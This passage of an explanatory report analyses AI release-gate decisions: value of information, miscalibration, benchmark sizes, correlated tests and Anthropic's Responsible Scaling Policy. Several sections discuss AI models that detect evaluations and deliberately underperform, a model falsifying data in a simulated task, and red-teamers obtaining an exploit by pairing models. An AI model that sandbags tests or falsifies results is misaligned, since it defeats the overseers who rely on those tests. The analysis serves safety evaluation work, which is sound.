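(0 + 16.0 + 91.0)/3 = 35.7 per 1,000 AI models

Without knowing the base rate, the developers can achieve at most 34.7, so learning it is worth about 1 correct hold per 1,000 AI models. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance of discovering that the rate is 10%. If every plausible rate were between 0.22% and 7.4%, learning the rate would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developers would use the gate anyway.

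For developers that together release ten AI models a year, knowing the base rate would be worth as much as avoiding one wrongful hold each year, or $1 billion under the earlier assumption about the cost of a year's delay. That could justify a lot of research, but improving the test might be a better use of the money. At the mean base rate, raising the test's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add 2.0 per 1,000, twice the value of knowing the base rate exactly.

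Real research gives imperfect information. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculate the expected gain from a study of a given size. As an illustration, suppose researchers could establish whether each of 20 comparable AI models was dangerous. If they found none or one, the developers should still use the gate. If they found two or more, the mean estimate would rise to at least 8.7% and the developers should hold everything. Such a study would be worth 0.45 per 1,000, almost half the value of perfect information. The researchers would have to confirm about 240 safe models in a row before releasing everything became the best policy.

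The developers can usually keep using the gate while research into the base rate continues. They should pause all releases until the research is finished only if it will be quick. Suppose the benefits and harms of release both build up evenly over a year, and the research reveals the exact base rate. For the AI models waiting for release, the value of that information then exceeds the net benefit lost to the delay only if the pause lasts less than about 11 weeks.

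### When the probabilities are wrong

A prediction rule is miscalibrated if its probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen. Using the wrong base rate is one cause. If developers believe the base rate is 2% when it is really 10%, they will think an AI model that passes the test has a 0.25% chance of being dangerous. The true figure is 1.4%, which is above the threshold for a hold.

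This kind of error is easy to correct when the outcomes are known. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a rule for predicting coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers had added extra positive cases to the training data, and at first the actual number of aneurysms was 5.4% of the number predicted. Adjusting the rule's baseline made the two numbers agree without changing how the rule ranked the patients. AI developers seldom have the outcome data needed for this adjustment.

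Miscalibration can also be hard to notice. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated rule may beat both treating everyone and treating no one, but still do considerably worse than it would after recalibration.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider the case where we know only how large the error in a predicted probability could be. They choose the cut-off that minimizes the greatest possible regret, which is the net benefit lost compared with the best cut-off in hindsight. Suppose a wrongful release is as bad as 100 wrongful holds. An AI model passes the test, and its developers put the probability of danger at 0.25% but could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. If the true probability is 2.25%, releasing the model is worse than holding it by 100 × 0.0225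 − 0.9775, or 1.27 wrongful holds. If the true probability is zero, holding is worse by one wrongful hold. The greatest regret from holding is therefore smaller, so the developers should hold. If they could be wrong by only 1.5 points, the greatest regret from releasing would be 0.77 wrongful holds, and they should release.

The general result depends on how the largest possible error compares with the threshold probability:

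- If the error is smaller than the threshold, the cut-off stays the same.
- If the error is between one and two times the threshold, the cut-off is twice the threshold minus the error.
- If the error is at least twice the threshold, the cut-off is zero and the developers should hold everything.

These cases cover thresholds low enough that the error could not push a probability above 100%. A 2-point error makes no difference at a threshold of 10% but removes any reason to test at a threshold of 0.99%. This is a serious problem for AI releases because a high harm weight requires more precision than any estimate of danger is likely to have.

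Caution of this kind can also make a prediction rule less useful. Rothblum and Yona tried the method on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries. More cautious cut-offs helped when the rule was built from little data, and also helped patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, for whom the rule was less reliable. But with more data, assuming a large error lost much of the rule's benefit.

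### Expected value or the worst case

A developer that distrusts its probabilities could ignore them and plan for the worst case. The next table shows the total loss from both errors per 1,000 AI models, measured in wrongful holds.

| Policy | Loss at 0.2% | Loss at 2% | Loss at 10% | Average loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4,067 | 9,100 |
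| Use the gate | 220 | 396 | 1,180 | **599** | **280** |
| Hold everything | 998 | 980 | 900 | 959 | 798 |

The gate has the lowest average loss, so it is the best choice by expected value, and it also minimizes the greatest regret. But a developer that wants the smallest worst-case loss should hold everything, since it would never lose more than 998. The developer has to apply this rule to total losses because net benefit is measured relative to releasing everything. Releasing everything therefore always scores zero in the table of net benefits, where it appears to have the best worst case.

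The best argument for a worst-case rule is that it needs only a list of possible base rates, while an average also needs their probabilities, which may be invented. Nothing in the example justifies giving each rate a one-third chance, and different probabilities could change the average. Averages are also less reassuring when one error could be catastrophic and irreversible, because many good releases afterward would not undo the harm.

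Expected value uses everything the developer knows, including that some possibilities are much less likely than others, and this is the best argument for it. A small change to the list of possible base rates can change the answer a worst-case rule gives. If the highest base rate in the example were 8% instead of 10%, the gate's worst loss would be 984 and the rule would favor the gate. Adding a rate of 30%, however unlikely, would make even the regret rule favor holding everything. Irreversible harm is a good reason for caution, but the harm weight should already include it. A developer that raises the harm weight for this reason and also uses a worst-case rule is counting the same concern twice.

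Expected value is the better rule for most releases if the developer can defend a rough mean for the base rate. A worst-case rule makes more sense when the developer can't do so and the release is irreversible. The highest base rate the developer considers credible strongly affects the result under either rule, since it can determine the worst case and accounted for 82% of the mean in this example. Outside reviewers of a release decision should therefore ask the developer to justify that rate first.

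## What a passed test proves: two analyses from 2026

The illustrative gate relies on a test that flags 90% of dangerous AI models and passes 80% of safe ones. Real developers seldom know these percentages. A developer is more likely to know that its AI model responded to several hundred harmful requests without once giving dangerous help, or passed 11 of 12 tests. Two papers from 2026 calculate how much such results should affect a release decision. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how many prompts an AI model must respond to safely, without a single failure, before the result justifies releasing it. Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, calculates how many tests an AI model should have to pass when no single test is reliable.

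### How far a clean result must lower the odds

As in the release-gate example, Kaur's rule allows a release only if the odds of danger after testing are no higher than 1/L. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that result from a dangerous AI model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. A clean result therefore justifies release only if:

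**likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)**

Suppose the harm weight is 100 and the prior odds are even, so the AI model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. The limit is then 1/100, so a clean result has to be at least 100 times as likely from a safe AI model as from a dangerous one. With the illustrative example's 2% base rate, the prior odds are 1 to 49 and the limit is 0.49, so a clean result only has to be about twice as likely from a safe AI model as from a dangerous one.

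### How many prompts are enough?

Kaur treats a benchmark as a series of independent trials. Each prompt asks for something harmful, and the harm rate is the share of prompts to which the AI model gives a harmful response. If a dangerous AI model has a harm rate of h, its chance of getting through n prompts cleanly is (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. Kaur assumes in the main examples that an acceptable AI model has half that harm rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is then:

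[(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]<sup>n</sup>

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous AI model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has half that rate, their chances of a clean result are 0.5% and 7.4%, so a clean result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by about 14. If the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, and a clean result divides the odds by only 1.3. A clean result proves less when harm is rarer, because a dangerous model would probably have produced one too.

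The next table shows how many clean prompts a developer with a harm weight of 100 needs. The column for even odds contains Kaur's figures. The other two columns are illustrative and use the same formula.

| Harm rate of a dangerous AI model | Even prior odds | 10% base rate | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 478 | 142 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,813 | 1,426 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 48,156 | 14,266 |

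The developer needs far fewer clean prompts at a 2% base rate because the odds start at 1 to 49 and only have to be about halved to reach 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the developer has to divide them by 100. Each clean prompt divides the odds by the same small factor, so halving them takes less than a sixth as many prompts as dividing them by 100.

The developer with the 2% base rate needs fewer prompts only because it has replaced most of the evidence with a belief about AI models in general. With a base rate below about 1%, the formula requires no prompts. A developer that says a few hundred prompts were enough should therefore publish the prior odds it used, which Kaur includes in a proposed reporting template.

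The harm weight affects the number of prompts less than the harm rate does. Raising the harm weight from 100 to 1,000 adds about 4,600 prompts in every column of the 0.1% row, while a tenfold fall in the harm rate multiplies the number of prompts by ten. This is reassuring because the epidemic forecasts left the harm weight uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but developers know even less about the harm rate.

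The largest of the eight public benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. With even odds, that is enough at a harm rate of 1% but less than a quarter of what a developer needs at 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new AI model has halved an old one's harm rate of 1%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### Where the harm rates come from

Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, and published measurements vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The AI model gave a harmful response to 5.3% of them when testers used it without standing instructions, but to 0.5% on Anthropic's consumer site, where every conversation begins with instructions that cover safety. The gap supports Kaur's warning that a harm rate does not depend on the AI model alone. It also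 depends on the testing procedure, the threat and the rule for deciding what counts as harmful.

OpenAI measured much lower rates for a different kind of failure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its AI models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, while an automated monitor looked for severe misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged 0.063% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are close to the pair that Kaur compares in the 0.1% row. With that many tasks, OpenAI could count the failures instead of relying on a clean result.

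The rates suggest that ordinary benchmarks are large enough for common failures, which is also Kaur's view. They don't show which row of the table applies to the dangers that matter most for release, because neither company measured how often an AI model gives working help with a mass-casualty weapon. Anthropic's graders also marked responses as harmful if they discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

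### Safe AI models rarely get a clean result

The formula measures how much a clean result proves, but not how often a safe AI model would achieve one. This is a serious problem if safe AI models also give some harmful responses. In the example with 915 prompts, an acceptable AI model has a harm rate of 0.5%, so it has only a 1% chance of a clean result. A developer that required one would hold back 99% of acceptable AI models.

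Fewer prompts help only a little. With an illustrative 2% base rate, harm weight of 100 and harm rate of 1%, the best gate that requires a clean result uses about 280 prompts. Its net benefit is 11.4 per 1,000 AI models, barely more than the 10.2 from holding everything. The minimum of 142 prompts is no better than holding everything, because a clean result then brings the odds only to the point where holding and releasing are equally good.

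A better gate would allow some failures. Suppose the developer uses 2,000 prompts, so that a dangerous AI model gives 20 harmful responses on average and an acceptable one gives 10. The likelihood ratio then favors release if the model gives no more than 13. This gate catches about 93% of dangerous AI models and passes about 86% of acceptable ones, for a net benefit of about 17.4. Kaur's own figures also support allowing some failures. A dangerous AI model with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts, so a single one is evidence of safety.

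Whether an AI model passes would remain a toss-up if its true harm rate were right at the cut-off. Jiang and Yang (2026) prove a similar result for factories in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. A manufacturing process exactly at the pass mark gets approved about half the time, however large the sample.

Allowing some failures makes sense when a test measures how often an AI model refuses bad requests, but it would be reckless when a single success proves a dangerous ability. If a model produces a working attack and the testers can reproduce it, that largely settles whether it has the ability. Kaur calculates that such a finding multiplies the odds of danger by 1 divided by the chance of a false positive, or by 20 if that chance is 5%. For these tests, it may be reasonable to assume that safe models never succeed. Developers would then need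 about half as many prompts as in the table, and every safe model would get a clean result.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

For any fixed number of prompts, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't provide enough evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could feasibly run. With that many prompts, the limit is about 1.4 in 100,000 if the result has to halve the odds of danger, which is almost exactly what the illustrative developers need. For a developer who starts from even odds with the same harm weight, the limit is about 9 in 100,000.

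A harm rate of 1 in 100,000 can still matter. If people sent a model with that rate a million harmful requests like those in the test, it would give harmful help about ten times. But a dangerous model with this rate would have a 37% chance of giving no harmful help on any of the test's 100,000 prompts, compared with 61% for an acceptable model.

When harms are this rare, a harmful response is more informative than a clean result. If an acceptable AI model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one, a single harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the model being tested is dangerous, while a clean result on 520 prompts barely changes them. On a benchmark of that size, a clean result is the stronger evidence only when the harm rate is above about 0.13%.

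Kaur doesn't claim that the rate for any particular danger, such as biological weapons, falls below the minimum harm rate, because the true rates are largely unknown. If a danger's rate does fall below it, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks for that danger and rely on other evidence. The limit of 100,000 prompts is debatable. OpenAI's simulation was already more than half that size, and a developer that could run a million prompts would lower the minimum harm rate tenfold. Writing a million prompts that are different enough to count separately would be harder than running them.

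### What counts as a separate trial

Benchmark authors often write many versions of the same request. An AI model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add little information. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts in AdvBench would count as about 153 independent prompts, barely meeting the illustrative developers' minimum of 142.

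The same correction applies to tests by outsiders. Anthropic hired 10a Labs to try to misuse Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The firm ran over 6,700 prompts and got no output that attackers could use as a weapon. If the prompts were independent and the harm rate to detect was 0.1%, this result would divide the odds of danger by about 29. If the prompts came in the same families of 25, it would divide them by only 2.7.

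Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working exploit by also using a less capable AI model. Whether this counts as no failures or four depends on the rule for attributing an attack to an AI model, and a larger sample would not show which rule to use.

Kaur also gives an example of a developer changing units in the middle of a calculation. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can use the report to estimate the share of prompts that can draw out a bad response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are bad. The share of bad responses is more relevant because users are exposed to responses.

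Even a large and varied benchmark may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. If an AI model behaves badly only in situations the benchmark leaves out, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often the model will cause harm. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the queries came from ordinary users and a safety benchmark should resemble attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks.

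### Skilled testers and reference AI models

A fixed list of prompts is an inefficient way to find a rare ability. A skilled tester can adjust each attempt after seeing the last response. Kaur extends the formula to this kind of testing by replacing the two harm rates with the chances that the whole procedure succeeds against a dangerous AI model and against a safe one. In medical terms these are the sensitivity and one minus the specificity. A pass therefore divides the odds of danger by:

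specificity/(1 − sensitivity)

For the illustrative test, this is 80/10, or 8. Kaur's example of a good procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous AI models and 10% of safe ones, so one pass divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. The limit on rare harms is therefore a reason to seek better testing methods as well as other kinds of evidence.

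A high success rate against dangerous AI models is not enough by itself. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, a pass divides the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.5. Five independent repetitions would still provide less evidence than a single run of the better procedure. Repetitions are independent only if each has a new tester or a fresh start, so 100 messages from an expert who bases each one on the last reply count as one trial.

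Developers can estimate a test's sensitivity by running it on reference AI models that have the dangerous ability, but a few models are not enough. If the test flags 9 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, a pass would divide the odds that a model has the ability by 1.8, which is too little to justify release at a 2% base rate and a harm weight of 100. Specificity is harder to measure. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible false-alarm rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how much a pass proves.

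### AI models that underperform on tests

A reference AI model is a poor guide if the AI model under test recognizes the evaluation and deliberately does badly. Suppose half of all dangerous AI models do this. The test's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, and a pass divides the odds that the AI model is dangerous by 1.5 instead of 8. With a 2% base rate, the odds after a pass are about 1 to 71, still above the limit of 1 to 100, so the developers should hold every AI model, even those that pass. The same is true whenever more than about a third of dangerous AI models deliberately underperform.

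Repeating the test doesn't help if a dangerous AI model underperforms every time. However many tests the developer adds, the model's chance of passing can't fall below the chance that it consistently underperforms. With a harm weight of 100 and even starting odds that the model is dangerous, the developer would therefore have to be at least 99% sure that a dangerous model would not consistently underperform. With the same harm weight and a 2% base rate, being 51% sure could be enough if the tests are otherwise perfect.

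Evidence about real AI models is mixed. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside testing group, three days to look for deception and sabotage by GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated task, the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. The 50.6% cannot go into the formula directly, because a model can mention a test without underperforming on it, but the 10,000 runs may prove much less than a sample of that size normally would.

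Anthropic searched for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts from dangerous capability evaluations, 500 on chemical and biological weapons and 300 on cyberattacks. Another AI model rated each transcript for signs of deliberate failure, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader would have caught every case and the transcripts were independent, the true rate of deliberate failure would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But it is uncertain how often the grader would notice it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers instruct it to. Researchers therefore need to check a search for underperformance against cases in which they know the AI model held back.

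### Requiring an AI model to pass several tests

Developers usually run many tests, and when the tests are unreliable, a natural response is to require an AI model to pass them all. Pollanen calculates the downside of this requirement when a team is choosing among checkpoints from a training run. In the paper, "positive" means acceptable, the reverse of medical usage, and "precision" is the share of cleared checkpoints that are actually acceptable.

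In the main example, there are 100 bad checkpoints for every good one. A bad checkpoint has a 30% chance of passing each test, and a good one has a 95% chance. The team wants 99% of the checkpoints it clears to be good, so it has to raise the ratio of good to bad from 1:100 to 99:1, a factor of 9,900. If the tests are independent, each required pass multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Eight passes multiply it by about 10,100, which is just enough, and 66% of the good checkpoints pass all eight tests.

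Tests are correlated when they tend to make the same mistakes. Pollanen models this by giving each checkpoint a hidden score on each test, which depends partly on a factor shared by all the tests and partly on chance. For a bad checkpoint, the shared factor measures how hard its flaw is for the whole set of tests to detect. The correlation is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from this factor.

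| Correlation | Tests needed for 99% | Good checkpoints kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The number of tests rises so quickly because a bad checkpoint that has passed several tests probably has a flaw they all tend to miss, so passing another proves little. An AI model that recognizes every evaluation and underperforms on all of them is an extreme case of this problem. Each additional test is also another chance for a good checkpoint to fail by mistake. At a correlation of 0.5, the team meets its target but discards more than nine in ten good checkpoints.

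With independent tests, the team would do better to run more of them and allow some failures. A rule that requires 15 passes out of 20 meets the 99% target and keeps nearly all the good checkpoints, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36%. Pollanen therefore recommends the most lenient rule that meets the target. But at a correlation of 0.3, no rule with 40 or fewer tests in Pollanen's comparison meets the target, and with 80 tests only a rule that requires passing all of them does.

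A lenient rule is suitable only when all the tests measure the same thing. Pollanen warns against using it to waive essential requirements. A developer should not let good results on biological weapons tests make up for a failure on cyberattack tests.

The figure of 5,182 depends on a pool in which 99% of the checkpoints are bad, so it is not a forecast for AI releases. If only 2% were bad, a single test with the same error rates would raise the share of good ones from 98% to 99.4%. The more useful lesson is that adding similar tests soon stops helping, so a developer with ten written tests of virology knowledge would probably learn more from a laboratory trial than from an eleventh written test.

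### A reliability target is also a harm weight

The earlier link between a 99% target and a harm weight of 99 extends to any level of precision. Using a gate is better than releasing nothing if the harm weight is below the number of good checkpoints it clears for each bad one:

**L < precision/(1 − precision)**

The next table applies this formula to Pollanen's example, which has 12 tests and 500 checkpoints, 10 of them good. The precision figures are Pollanen's, and the limits on the harm weight are illustrative.

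| Passes required | Precision if correlation is 0.2 | Highest harm weight | Precision if correlation is 0.4 | Highest harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 56.9% | 1.3 | 26.5% | 0.4 |
| 11 of 12 | 79.2% | 3.8 | 40.2% | 0.7 |
| 12 of 12 | 93.7% | 15 | 61.6% | 1.6 |

If the team thinks the correlation is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, it will calculate that the strictest gate is worth using up to a harm weight of 15, when the true limit is 1.6. For a team with a harm weight of 10, using this gate would be better than releasing nothing by the equivalent of about 2 wrongful holds if the correlation were 0.2, but worse by about 36 if it were 0.4. The expected number of bad checkpoints released is 0.4 at the lower correlation and 4.3 at the higher one, even though each test is equally accurate in both cases.

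The formula can be used to check whether a gate is better than releasing nothing, but not to find the best gate. Suppose the team has a harm weight of 3, which corresponds to a target of 75%. Under Pollanen's rule, it would require 11 passes out of 12, the most lenient gate above 75%. If the correlation is 0.2, requiring all 12 would be better. The team would wrongly hold about 2.4 more good checkpoints but avoid releasing about 1.8 bad ones, which are as harmful as 5.5 wrongful holds. The rule misses this because the target applies to the average of all the checkpoints that pass, and those that pass exactly 11 tests are much riskier than the average. Doctors can make the same mistake when they use the average number of biopsies per cancer to choose a threshold. A developer that knows its harm weight should therefore compare the net benefit of each gate directly.

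Counting every rejected checkpoint as a wrongful hold may also exaggerate the downside of a strict gate. A team usually releases only one checkpoint from a training run, so it loses little by rejecting four good ones if six others pass. If the correlation is 0.2 and checkpoints pass independently, Pollanen puts the chance that at least one good checkpoint passes all 12 tests at 99.99%. But the precision figures apply to a random checkpoint that passes, and the one the team picks may be better or worse.

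### Estimating the correlation

A team can't estimate the correlation from a public leaderboard. Strong AI models tend to do well on most benchmarks and weak ones badly, so the scores would be correlated even if the tests never missed the same flaw. Pollanen's correlation applies separately to good and bad checkpoints, so estimating it requires knowing which are which.

The statistical model is also simple, since it gives every test the same error rates and assumes that a single shared factor explains all the correlation. Real tests may share several weaknesses, such as using the same source of questions. Correlation can also make tests more informative when their results are combined. Suppose bad checkpoints always pass both of two tests or fail both, while good ones always pass exactly one. Each test alone could be no better than chance, but together they would identify every bad checkpoint.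 The growth from 8 tests to 5,182 therefore applies to one kind of correlation. Neither Pollanen nor Kaur tested their method on a record of real release decisions, and Pollanen's error rates are hypothetical.

A developer could begin to fill this gap by running every test on each of its reference AI models. This would show how often each test misses a model and how often two tests miss the same one. If two tests each miss 10% of the reference models and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 1%. If they instead miss the same 8%, the second test adds little. Telling these two cases apart would take dozens of reference models, which would have to differ from one another as real AI models do.

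## Anthropic: from fixed safety levels to a risk-benefit determination

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before its tests had settled whether the AI model was dangerous. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, relied at the time on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as AI models became more capable. Every earlier Anthropic model had run under ASL-2. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, but acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it did not yet know whether the model needed the stricter level.

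A model reached the ASL-3 capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any AI model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, improved more modestly and stayed under ASL-2.

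None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But the policy required ASL-3 for any AI model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. It said that determining whether an AI model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, and that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed ASL-3 was unnecessary.

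The most important new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and responses in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They added some computing costs and inevitably blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that stored them.

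### What harm weight would justify acting early?

If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, adding ASL-3 protections was a wrongful hold, though a much cheaper one than a delay. Let q be the probability that the AI model had crossed the threshold. Adding the protections is the better choice if:

**L ≥ (1 − q)/q**

| Probability that the AI model has crossed | Lowest harm weight that justifies acting |
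|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

Anthropic did not publish a probability. "Could not rule out" might mean 20% or 1%, so we can infer little about the company's harm weight from its decision on Opus 4. With published probabilities, that decision would give a lower limit on the harm weight, and the decision on Sonnet 4 would give an upper limit. For example, if Anthropic had put the probability at 20% for Opus 4 and 0.1% for Sonnet 4, its choices would imply a harm weight between 4 and 999.

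Acting early is easy to justify when the protections are cheap. In the epidemic example, a dangerous AI model caused expected harm of $105 billion a year, and a year's delay cost the public $1 billion. Suppose unnecessary classifiers cost only $50 million a year in blocked requests and extra computing. The harm weight is then 2,100, and a developer should add the classifiers if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.05%. If they prevented half the harm, the threshold would rise to only about 0.1%.

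Anthropic's wish to practice running the classifiers strengthens the case for adding them. If the practice was worth more than the inconvenience, adding them was right however low the probability of danger. That wish also makes the decision weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if the only safe option were a long delay.

### Why Anthropic replaced the fixed levels

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

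Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued without any, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

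Anthropic had also found it too rigid to list in advance the safeguards future models would need. It now uses the ASLs only to describe the safeguards it already has. For future dangers, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

Thresholds were also becoming harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its AI models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

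The new policy added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals that Anthropic grades itself against, although they are not firm commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its AI models and must explain whether their benefits justify the risks.

### Thresholds in words

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

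| Danger | Capability threshold | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | The AI model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause one |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | A well-funded team can use the AI model in place of a world-leading specialist | Even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
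| Sabotage by AI | An AI model with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | AI models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Neither users nor company insiders will get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and AI models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

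The policy does not define "strong" or "significantly" in numbers, and the meaning of "significantly" could change a decision. Under the earlier assumptions of 1 million deaths and a $1 billion delay, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual risk of an epidemic gives a harm weight of about 9, and an increase of 1 percentage point gives about 88. Under the illustrative test, developers should release everything in the first case and use the gate in the second. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether an argument for safety was strong enough.

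Anthropic's own plans are more definite for some dangers than for others. For known types of weapon, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it lists projects such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to check the logs for problems. Anthropic says it can't guarantee on its own that such advanced AI will be safe.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide how it affects development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

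### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also rated the risks from automated research and biological weapons as low, but he doubts that the terms "very low," "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

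Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued AI development outweigh the risks. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits it listed include setting an example with strong safeguards, sharing information about risks, and supporting safety laws. It also cited its long delay in releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful AI model that it first gave to selected partners. Anthropic's February report also has a section on the benefits of "operating as a frontier AI company."

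These are mostly benefits of having Anthropic in the industry, whereas a release decision depends on the benefits of one AI model. A company can pass a cost-benefit test overall even if one of its models has expected harms that exceed its benefits. Suppose a company's AI models bring the public $50 billion in benefits a year and $30 billion in expected harm. If one model accounts for $5 billion of the benefits and $20 billion of the harm, the public would be better off if the company held that model back.

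The report does contain some probabilities. For a new type of biological weapon, Mowshowitz describes an estimate with three steps:

1. Each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt.
2. Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
3. A finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of causing a catastrophe, whether deliberately or by accident.

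Anthropic put the high end of the total at 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three ranges gives exactly these totals if there are ten potential attackers.

These figures give a rough harm weight. Anthropic noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expected the worst biological attacks to be at least ten times as damaging. The table uses $200 billion for "hundreds of billions". Its other assumptions are that a dangerous AI model accounts for all of the risk, a year's delay costs $1 billion, and developers have the illustrative test.

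| Estimate | Annual probability | Expected harm per year | Harm weight | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
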